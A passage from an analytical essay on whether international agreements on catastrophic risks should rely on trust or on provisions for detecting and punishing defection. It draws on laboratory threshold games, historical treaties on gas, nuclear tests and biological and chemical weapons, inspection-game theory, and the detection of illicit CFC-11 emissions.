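Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no difference. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the average chance of success from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference was not statistically significant. Groups given the more precise warning could have eliminated the risk by contributing $132, or $22 a person. Most aimed for about $120, or $20 a person, and only two of the ten reached $132. Aiming for the lower amount saved each player about $2 but left a large chance of losing 90% of their remaining money.

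Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) then made the target harder to reach in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version of the experiment. Each player had 40 tokens and would lose 90% of their remaining tokens if the group fell short. Every group reached the target when it was exactly 100 tokens, but only 64% did when it was exactly 150. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that knowing the target exactly may not be enough for groups to reach it if that requires a large contribution.

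A likely reason is that, with the harder target, a single defector can make it pointless for the others to continue. If one of the five gives nothing towards a target of 100, the other four can give 25 tokens each and still keep 15, which is better than the 4 they would keep if nobody had contributed. With a target of 150, they would have to give 37.5 each and would keep only 2.5, which is less than if nobody had contributed.

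Only 28% of groups contributed at least 150 when the target could be anything from 100 to 200. In two other versions, players began with a target somewhere between 50 and 150, then learned halfway through that it was higher but less uncertain. They then contributed much more, but only 28% of groups with the less precise warning and 36% of those with the more precise one reached 150. Neither share was significantly higher than among groups that faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start. Players' initial pledges predicted their group's final contribution poorly, though the pledges they made halfway through were more accurate. So it may be a mistake to rely on promises that governments made before they knew how much restraint would be necessary.

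### A minority that exhausts a resource

In all these games, defectors risked their own money along with everyone else's. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied a loss that falls entirely on people who come later. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next group. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group has played, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

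Most players (68%) took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second group had survived the first, and none was still full by the fourth group. In most groups that exhausted their pool, only a minority of players had taken too much.

The number of players explains most of this. If each player has a 68% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.68⁵, or about 15%, close to the survival rate of four in 18 pools. Some cooperators took less than their share, which could make up for a greedy player, but this didn't happen often enough to save most pools.

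Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five had to take the median proposal. All 20 pools in this version survived until the game ended. Under voting, it takes three greedy players to exhaust a pool instead of one, which would raise the chance of survival from 15% to 81% even if people were no more cooperative than before. People also became more cooperative, as the share who proposed 10 units or less rose to 88%, which brings the expected chance of survival to almost 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people want to conserve the pool but take too much because they fear others will waste their sacrifice, and that a binding vote removes this fear.

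In another version, three players had to follow a vote among themselves while the other two could take whatever they liked. This worked much less well than binding everyone. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate longer games, in which 84% of pools survived 15 groups if everyone had to obey the vote, but only 1.5% did if two players were exempt. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

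A binding vote would also help with the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example with ten governments, there was an 82% chance that at least one would underestimate the danger enough to defect, but the chance that a majority would do so is only about 0.2%. The experiment shows how valuable enforcing such a vote would be, but there a computer enforced it, and ten sovereign governments have no equivalent. A government that loses a vote on the virus pact can still open a laboratory.

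### What small stakes can show

These experiments are best at showing how a rule or a piece of information affects results. Some groups faced a tipping point of exactly 150 chips and others faced a range of 140 to 160. Conditions were otherwise identical, so the range is the most plausible explanation for the difference in their results. Uncertainty also reduced success in later experiments with other people and rules. But success rates varied widely between designs, and Hurlstone and colleagues caution that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such games to the real climate problem.

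The small sums used in laboratory games matter little to the theory. Barrett and Dannenberg's limit of 15.8 chips comes from dividing the loss by the net cost of a chip, so multiplying both by a billion would leave it unchanged. But this assumes that a loss a billion times larger is exactly a billion times worse. A catastrophe that killed most of a country's people might be worse than any sum of money could represent, and Barrett notes that if harm had no upper limit, each country might want to do everything it could to prevent it, regardless of what the others did. In this respect, laboratory games may underestimate how much restraint people would show.

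In other ways the laboratory is too favourable to cooperation. The experimenter tells the players the odds, so nobody can dismiss the danger as a mistake. In most of these games players cannot cheat in secret, because the computer counts every contribution. Nobody suffered an irreversible loss either, since the unlucky players only went home with less money than they had hoped for.

Hauser and colleagues also found that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones tended to have more sustainable energy policies. This fits their experimental results on voting, but it concerns decisions within countries, where governments can enforce them.

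The experiments are also much too small to show that an arrangement is safe enough. All 25 groups reached the known target of 100 tokens, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. To show with the same confidence that no more than one group in 1,000 would fail, researchers would need about 3,000 groups of five, or 15,000 people, with no failures.

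## What past agreements show, with and without provision for defection

Governments have made agreements about weapons that could kill far more people than any experiment could put at risk. In several cases they made two agreements on the same or a closely related danger, one with almost no provision for defection and one with much more. Comparing the two holds the weapon roughly constant, but not the leaders, the decade or the state of international politics, so these pairs are much weaker evidence than two versions of the same experiment.

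### Poison gas

In the Hague Declaration of 1899, states including Germany, France and Russia promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Britain joined in 1907, and the United States refused. The declaration applied only in wars among its parties, and it had no inspections or penalties. When war began in 1914, no army had gas masks for its infantry.

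On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from more than 5,000 cylinders, and the wind carried it over the French lines. German officials defended the attack by arguing that a cylinder was not a projectile and that the French had already used tear gas. A German deserter had described the cylinders to the French about a week earlier, but their commanders did little in response, so most of the soldiers did not know of the breach until the gas reached them.

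The Allied line broke over several kilometres, but the German command had treated the attack as a trial and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. The Allies improvised masks within days and released their own chlorine at Loos five months later. This removed the German advantage but did not restore the earlier restraint, and all the main armies used gas until the end of the war. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, by the usual estimate.

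The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Goldblat (1997) points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the protocol left states free to develop, produce and stockpile them. Many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy broke the protocol. These states had promised only not to use the weapons first, and they kept stocks in case an enemy did.

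The main European powers did not use gas against each other's armies or cities in the Second World War, although Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with it in extermination camps. Britain had given out tens of millions of gas masks by the time the war began. In May 1942, Churchill announced that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it on the Soviet army. Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers thought the Allies probably had it too, so a mistaken belief was part of the deterrent.

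Countries that had signed the protocol still used gas against victims who could not retaliate. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to it when Italy used mustard gas there in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. The weapon and the rule were much the same as in Europe, but the victims had little gas of their own and no way to strike the attacker's cities. This supports the view that retaliation mattered more than the promise. The evidence is not conclusive, because gas also suited fast-moving armies poorly, many officers disliked it, and colonial racism made some governments readier to use it against Africans and Asians.

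Keeping a stock for retaliation had its own dangers. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard-gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The leak injured more than 600 servicemen and killed over 80, as well as an unknown number of civilians. Doctors were slow to recognise the injuries because the cargo was secret.

### Nuclear tests

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government announced its own suspension without signing an agreement, and no inspectors checked for preparations for new tests. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February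 1960.

At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have begun during the negotiations. Western instruments for detecting explosions could not detect the decision to prepare them.

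The United States was not ready to resume testing. It carried out a small underground test after two weeks but needed almost eight months to begin a full series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. His complaint closely matches the loss of vigilance in the models of repeated games, where players stop preparing for defection because they see none.

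Khrushchev broke a clear promise, but whether the Soviet Union broke an agreement is open to argument. Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, and Soviet officials pointed to the French tests.

The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, partly because the parties could not agree on the inspections needed to distinguish them from earthquakes. Each side could detect most forbidden tests from a distance with its own aircraft, instruments and satellites. A party could withdraw on three months' notice.

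The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government adopt four safeguards:

- an active programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations

The first three safeguards adopted with the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty kept testing capacity in reserve, because the United States had been unprepared to resume atmospheric tests when the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in 1961. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

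None of the three original parties has openly tested in the atmosphere since. Both superpowers let radioactive debris from underground tests drift across borders, which the treaty forbade, but they complained to each other and stayed in the treaty. Tolerating small, ambiguous breaches also works best in repeated games where players sometimes make mistakes.

The comparison with the moratorium gives less support to provision for defection than it appears to, though, because the treaty left governments with much less reason to cheat. The moratorium covered every test, while the treaty allowed both sides to keep developing weapons underground, and the United States alone carried out about 700 more tests. The standing ability to resume atmospheric tests was never used, and it is impossible to say whether it deterred anyone or was unnecessary.

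### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, comes closest of these agreements to relying on trust alone. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons and to destroy any they had within nine months. According to Goldblat, they did not have to declare what they held, prove that they had destroyed it, or admit inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state might have a veto. Negotiators rejected a proposal that the permanent members give up their veto over investigations. Medical help for the victim of an attack was also optional.

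The convention also barred parties from keeping germs to retaliate against a defector, though they could keep vaccines, masks and detectors.

According to Goldblat, the negotiators accepted this because biological weapons were unpredictable and of little use in battle, so they thought a cheat would gain no significant military advantage. In the terms used here, they judged T to be only slightly above R and S only slightly below P. Chemical weapons were predictable and took effect immediately, so the same governments thought it impossible to ban them without intrusive inspection.

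But the negotiators also wanted the ban to prevent scientific advances from making biological weapons more attractive. This undermines their case for leaving out verification, because even if cheating is harmless while the weapons are poor, it stops being harmless once somebody improves them.

According to a 2013 slide presentation from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Union began using genetic engineering to improve its biological weapons in 1972, the year the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. When the convention took effect, the Soviet government declared that it had no such weapons. The presentation lists five military sites, about 45 institutes and plants under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and five agricultural institutes working on diseases of livestock and crops. Their projects included plague and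 anthrax bacteria that resisted several antibiotics. At one institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 had the clearance to know that the work was for attack.

It is still unclear why the Soviet Union did this. According to CISSM, nobody has established whom the Soviet military planned to use the weapons against, or in what circumstances. The known delivery systems were bombs and spray tanks for aircraft, and a version for long-range missiles was never completed. Part of the push came from scientists who wanted money for molecular genetics and told the leadership in 1971 that the field could produce better weapons. The negotiators may have been right that biological weapons had little military value, but they were wrong to conclude from this that nobody would build them. The payoff table treats a government as a single player, but a ministry or laboratory within it can have its own incentive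 to defect.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In March 1980, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and scientists debated that account for years. The decisive information came from people inside the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet government with his evidence in May 1990 and asked to settle the matter quietly, because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

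CISSM concludes that, without verification, a state was able to cheat successfully for 18 years. With the running example's payoffs, a punishment that begins 18 rounds after the first defection deters only a government with a discount factor above about 0.94. In this case, no real punishment followed even after those 18 years. Western and Russian experts visited each other's sites from 1992 to 1994. The visits stopped after Russian negotiators began to demand detailed rules before any visit to the military sites, as well as access to American military laboratories abroad. By 2013, Russia had still not given a full account of the Soviet programme.

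The lack of inspectors also made it hard to clear up false accusations. In 1981, the American government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, where witnesses described a yellow substance falling from aircraft. Scientists later found that the substance was largely wild honeybee droppings, and several laboratories failed to confirm the toxins. Goldblat observes that no impartial body existed that could clear a state under suspicion. In the early 1980s, the United States therefore could not prove this accusation, which was probably false, or another it was making at the time, which was true.

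Governments later tried to add verification. In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) recount that experts assessed 21 possible measures between 1991 and 1993, and negotiators then met for 24 sessions from 1995 to 2001. Their last full draft had over 1,200 pairs of square brackets marking disputed wording. The chairman proposed a compromise text, but the United States rejected it as ineffective. The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence secrets, and its drug companies feared losing trade secrets. Revill and colleagues note that other major powers shared some of these concerns.

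They do not think returning to the old draft would be realistic. They suggest that governments reassess the technology, agree on exactly how to raise and investigate a suspected breach, and expand the convention's support unit, which had three staff. At the end of 2022 the parties created a working group on strengthening the convention, but the convention still has no inspectors.

### A ban with inspectors

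The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 with almost all the safeguards against defection that the biological convention lacked. Its parties must declare their stocks and factories, destroy the weapons under observation and accept routine inspections of their chemical industry. A party can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though none has done so. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

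Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces dropped chlorine several times from 2014 and used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people.

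Inspection did not prevent Syria's breach, but it made the breach smaller and much easier to expose. Most of the declared stock was out of the country within a year. Chlorine has too many ordinary uses to ban, which is partly why it appeared so often in later attacks. Investigators published their finding on the Khan Shaykhun sarin attack within seven months, whereas an admission about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak took 13 years.

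The response was much weaker than the detection. Russia used its veto to end the joint UN investigation in November 2017. The treaty's members then gave its own organisation the power to name culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States launched missiles at a Syrian airbase after Khan Shaykhun and struck again with Britain and France in 2018, after another chemical attack. None of this recovered the hidden stocks. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the inspectors estimated that there might be more than 100 sites to examine, several times the number that government had declared.

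Syria is also an unusual case because it joined only to avoid being bombed, so its conduct is better evidence about how a determined cheat behaves than about how an ordinary party does.

### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

The best case for trust in the history of arms control is a set of nuclear pledges that Washington and Moscow made in 1991 and 1992 with no treaty or inspections. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended those steps for Russia in January 1992.

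Both sides quickly did much of what they had promised. By the middle of 1992, the United States had completed its withdrawals, and the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics had been moved to Russia. The Soviet Union is thought to have had well over 10,000 tactical warheads in 1991. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia now has about 1,794. Some of the older weapons would have been scrapped anyway, but a fall of that size is hard to explain unless Russia kept most of its promise.

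Russia probably did not keep all of its pledges. American officials have complained for years that it retained warheads for its ground forces that it had pledged to eliminate. Russian officials have described the pledges as gestures of goodwill. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by counting launchers, because almost every Russian launcher for these weapons can also carry conventional ones, and Kristensen and colleagues have little confidence in their own figure. Russia may also have reversed part of the withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that Putin has said he placed tactical weapons in Belarus, one of the countries from which Russia had removed them by 1992.

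These promises were unusually easy to keep because each government could gain from its own withdrawals even if the other did nothing. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had raised the fear that somebody might steal small nuclear weapons from a collapsing state, which would have endangered both sides. Many of the weapons had also lost their military purpose because the Soviet army was leaving eastern Europe.

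A betrayal would also have changed little. Both sides still had thousands of long-range warheads, and a separate treaty with inspections, signed that July, covered many of them. The United States kept nuclear cruise missiles for its submarines in storage for about two decades. If T is 3 and R is 4, as in the stag hunt, but cooperating alone is only 0.1 worse than mutual defection, the trust threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, which even leaders who had been enemies for 40 years could reach.

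Bush's approach also required less than complete trust. He acted first and without conditions, but in steps he could have stopped or partly reversed. The episode shows that governments can make large cuts without verification when those cuts expose them to little risk, but it doesn't show that they could have given up their long-range weapons the same way.

### New START after its inspectors left

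A more recent test is the New START treaty, which from 2011 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

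Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the American government declined. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends that decision, citing the argument that Russia had flouted the treaty for years, so the United States would in effect have been binding only itself, and that the limits took no account of China. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, repeated Putin's condition, telling parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (CBS News, *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

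The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds that there were still no negotiations on a new treaty.

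There is not enough public evidence to tell whether the limits have held. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The last American figure, for March 2023, was 1,419. In January 2025, the US State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit in the previous year, but thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number of warheads at times.

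Kristensen and colleagues wrote in the spring of 2026 that Russia "appears to remain below the limits". Yet they estimate that Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. That makes 1,596 before counting any bombers, which is above the treaty limit of 1,550. They explain that the treaty counted bomber weapons differently, but that does not account for the excess in missile warheads. The excess more likely comes from their assumptions about how many warheads each missile carries, such as five on each of the old SS-18s. The estimate is too uncertain to establish whether Russia is 50 warheads above the limit or 50 below it.

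Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 1,370 warheads on missiles in February 2026. Adding one for each nuclear bomber, as the treaty did, still gives a total below the limit. They also count about 1,930 warheads in reserve, some of which the United States could load onto missiles and aircraft.

This reserve is one reason the situation is less fragile than it sounds. Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% in the same way, but it could load only its bombers within days. Loading submarines could take months, and land-based missiles several years. The response window, the time after detecting a defection during which a response still helps, is therefore fairly long for most of the arsenal. Even a few hundred extra warheads would not destroy the other side's submarines at sea.

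The two governments have shown apparent restraint for less than a year, and they can watch each other by satellite and respond in kind, so their restraint is weak evidence about trust alone. It is also unclear how long the restraint will last. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that both countries planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. If planners on either side stop believing this, they may build for the worst case, and without inspections they will have less evidence to reassure them.

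### Why the record flatters trust

There are too few past agreements for a count of the broken ones to show reliably whether provision for defection helps. Trust does badly on such a count, since the Hague Declaration, the test moratorium and the biological convention all relied on it and were all broken. But adding a few forgotten agreements that worked would change the proportions considerably.

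A larger problem is that some breaches never come to light. A historian writing in 1978 could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, with no proven violation in its first three years. If outsiders have a 5% chance each year of exposing a secret breach, about 60% of breaches will still be secret after ten years and about 36% after twenty. Inspectors find more breaches, so an inspected treaty can look worse than an uninspected one even if its parties cheat less. Syria's violations are known in such detail partly because investigators were looking for them.

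Compliance may also be high because a treaty requires very little. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly sign treaties that require them to do little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states usually obey their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper cooperation usually creates a greater temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

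The condition for cooperation in a repeated game, δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), gives the same result. If cheating gains only 0.1, so that T is 4.1 instead of 5, a government will keep the agreement even if it values next year only 5% as much as this year. Almost any government would meet that condition, so a perfect record under such a treaty would not show that the same governments would comply if cheating gained them ten times as much.

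Several of these agreements fit this argument. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground testing, and the 1991 withdrawals mostly concerned weapons that both sides were glad to give up. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits less well. It required the United States and Russia to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons at great expense, and they did, although many of the weapons were old and both governments had already decided to get rid of them. It also had the strongest inspections of these agreements, as Downs and his colleagues would expect.

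Governments also make more provision for defection when they expect more cheating. The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left out verification because they thought biological weapons were nearly useless, but insisted on it for chemical weapons because those were useful. Agreements based on trust therefore tend to cover the easier cases, so if they fail about as often as agreements with provision, that is evidence against relying on trust.

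Timing biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because in most of these pairs the agreement with more provision for defection came later. The governments of 1925 had seen what gas did, those of 1963 had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, and those that concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention did so after the Cold War. They might have kept even a bare promise better than their predecessors did. The use of gas in Ethiopia and China is valuable evidence because timing cannot explain it.

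### Broken promises and catastrophes

None of these breaches caused an irreversible catastrophe. Gas caused only a small part of the deaths in the First World War, and the countries that fought in it negotiated about gas again within ten years. The Soviet tests of 1961 spread fallout around the world but did not stop the negotiations that led to the treaty of 1963. The Soviet biological programme, the largest known breach of any of these agreements, killed dozens of people in one city.

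The record is therefore much better evidence of how often governments defect than of how often a defection leads to catastrophe. The trust-based promise on gas failed after 16 years, the one on nuclear tests after less than three, and the one on biological weapons from the start. The other parties were protected because each breach could do only limited damage. Chlorine could not defeat an army in a day, and a biological attack on the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation.

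Luck helped limit the harm from the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The wind carried the spores over a narrow strip on the southern edge of the city, and anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. The Soviet military had also turned smallpox, which is contagious, into a weapon. A similar leak of smallpox could have started an epidemic that no party to the convention had agreed to help contain.

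The biological convention's 51 years without such an epidemic are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the hazard had been constant at 5.7% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through those years without one. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore cannot rule out a hazard that high, nor can it rule out one as low as one in 10,000 a year. At the higher rate, a catastrophe in the next 50 years would be about 95% likely. No such record could include a breach that destroyed civilisation, because no historians would survive to document it.

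## What provision for defection must contain and what it costs

For 18 years, nobody proved that the Soviet Union was hiding a biological weapons programme. Investigators proved within months that Syria had used sarin, but few consequences followed. A government that prepares for defection therefore has to ask whether it would detect a breach in time and how it could respond.

### How likely detection has to be

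Suppose B is considering a single secret breach. If A doesn't find out in time, B gains G compared with keeping the pact. If A does find out in time, it responds and leaves B worse off by L. When the chance of timely detection is q, B can expect to gain (1 − q)G and lose qL, so it does better to keep the pact if

q ≥ G / (G + L).

With L at 5, the chance of timely detection must be at least 67% if G is 10 and 95% if G is 100. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) states the same condition as a limit on the chance of missing a violation, here 33% and 5%. In the repeated game, an annual chance of detection of 5.6% was enough to deter a patient partner, but a breach in that game gained only 1 a year and A could still punish it later.

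A can meet the condition by improving detection, which raises q, or by responding more heavily, which raises L. If B's gain comes from A's weakness, A can also lower G by keeping reserve capacity or limiting the damage. With G at 100 and L at 5, either raising L to 50 or cutting G to 10 lowers the required chance to 0.67.

False alarms make deterrence harder. If A sometimes accuses an innocent B and responds as though it were guilty, B has less to lose by cheating. With a probability a of a false alarm, the condition becomes

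q ≥ (G + aL) / (G + L).

At G = 10 and L = 5, a 10% chance of a false alarm raises the requirement from 0.67 to 0.70, and a 50% chance raises it to 0.83. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, derived a condition of this kind for short-notice inspections of Soviet and American sites. They point out that A can't solve the problem by acting on weaker evidence, because it would miss fewer violations but make more false accusations. Only a better verification system reduces both errors.

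Timely detection matters a great deal when a breach can be final. Suppose a secret laboratory would give B a decisive weapon after 12 months, and A has a 10% chance of discovering the laboratory each month. A then has a 72% chance of discovering it within the year, enough to deter B if G is 10 and L is 5. But if A needs three months to agree on and carry out a response, only the first nine months count, and the chance falls to 61%, which is too low to deter B. In the repeated game, late detection gave B a few more profitable rounds, but here a discovery in the thirteenth month is too late to help. If G were 100, A would need 29 months in which a discovery still left time to respond, at the same monthly rate of discovery.

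### Why some cheating survives inspection

Inspections take money and effort, so A would skip them if it were certain that B was complying. But B would cheat if it were certain that A wasn't inspecting. Game theorists call this the inspection game. Dresher (1962) gave an early analysis for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey the later work, which extends to auditing and environmental surveillance.

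Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both choose at random. Let an inspection cost A an amount c, and let catching a violation be worth D to A. If B violates with probability v, an inspection brings A an expected vD, so A is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when

v = c / D.

If B cheated more often than this, A would always inspect and B would stop cheating. If B cheated less often, A would stop inspecting and B would start again. By the same reasoning, A inspects just often enough to leave B indifferent between cheating and complying. If an inspection always finds the violation, A inspects with probability G / (G + L).

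If an inspection costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 20, B violates 5% of the time. If catching one is worth 1,000, the rate is 0.1%. B violates less often as catching a violation becomes more valuable, but the rate never reaches zero while inspections cost anything. A rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 5% chance of at least one violation in 50 years.

Avenhaus applies the same model to ticket inspectors in Munich. There the transport company collects a fine when it catches a fare dodger, so the share of passengers who travel without a ticket should equal the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. At that rate, the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away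 before a check.

The result that cheating never stops depends on A deciding each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If A could bind itself to inspect with a probability slightly above G / (G + L), B would always do better to comply. Theorists call this inspector leadership, and Avenhaus shows that in his model it can secure full compliance even when inspections sometimes raise false alarms. A permanent inspectorate comes close to such a commitment if its budget is guaranteed rather than open to cuts every year.

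A also has to avoid letting B know when it is safe to cheat. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution for when B can count them. Suppose a treaty allows six inspections a year, at most one a month, and B would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from a successful violation. Under the best random schedule, the inspections run out before the last month in about 18% of years, compared with about 55% for three inspections and about 1% for nine. In those years, B can comply until the last inspection and then cheat with no risk of being caught. A treaty can prevent this by always leaving some chance of another inspection.

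### Inspectors in the wrong building

These models assume that the inspectors visit the site where the cheating happens. In 1969 Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency then checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, mainly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Its inspectors came about twice a year and found the material in place. The agency had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere but had never used it to look for a hidden programme.

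After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country. They found a nuclear weapons programme that employed thousands of people and had been trying to enrich uranium at undeclared plants. Some of the secret work had been done at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors used to visit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that Iraq had also hidden the extent of the programme from American intelligence and had come very close to a weapon.

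A government that wants to cheat will choose the route A is least likely to detect. If A has a 95% chance of detecting a violation at a declared site and a 5% chance of detecting one anywhere else, the q in the deterrence condition is 5%, and more visits to declared sites such as Tuwaitha in Iraq would not raise it.

The declared material was not entirely safe either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb within months. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all there. Iraq could have begun removing it the day after they left, and an inspection six months later might have come after the bomb was finished. The bombing of Iraq in January 1991 ended the attempt.

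In 1997, the agency's member states approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to close the first of these gaps. A country that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take samples from walls and equipment, where a few particles may show that somebody has enriched uranium nearby. This makes a complete set of hidden plants harder to run, because a country that cheats has to hide its suppliers, staff and waste as well as its main factory.

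The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but the countries with the most to hide are free to refuse it. Iran applied it for some years and stopped in 2021. Inspectors also can't go wherever they like without a reason. But the protocol does address the actual fault, which was that inspectors relied on Iraq to tell them where to look.

### A breach that showed up in the air

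A better-hidden breach, of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, was discovered without inspectors. Under the treaty, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By 2010 they were supposed to have stopped almost all production of CFC-11, which was once commonly used to make insulating foam. The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, and they reported close to zero.

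In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, measured at remote stations, was still falling, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Old refrigerators and buildings still leak the gas, but such a large and sudden increase in leaks was hard to explain, so new production was the most likely cause.

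The remote stations could not show where the gas came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations on South Korean and Japanese islands, where the readings rise when the wind has passed over a source. They combined the readings with weather models and found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and it accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They couldn't trace the rest, partly because large areas of the world had no suitable stations. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam companies, several of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

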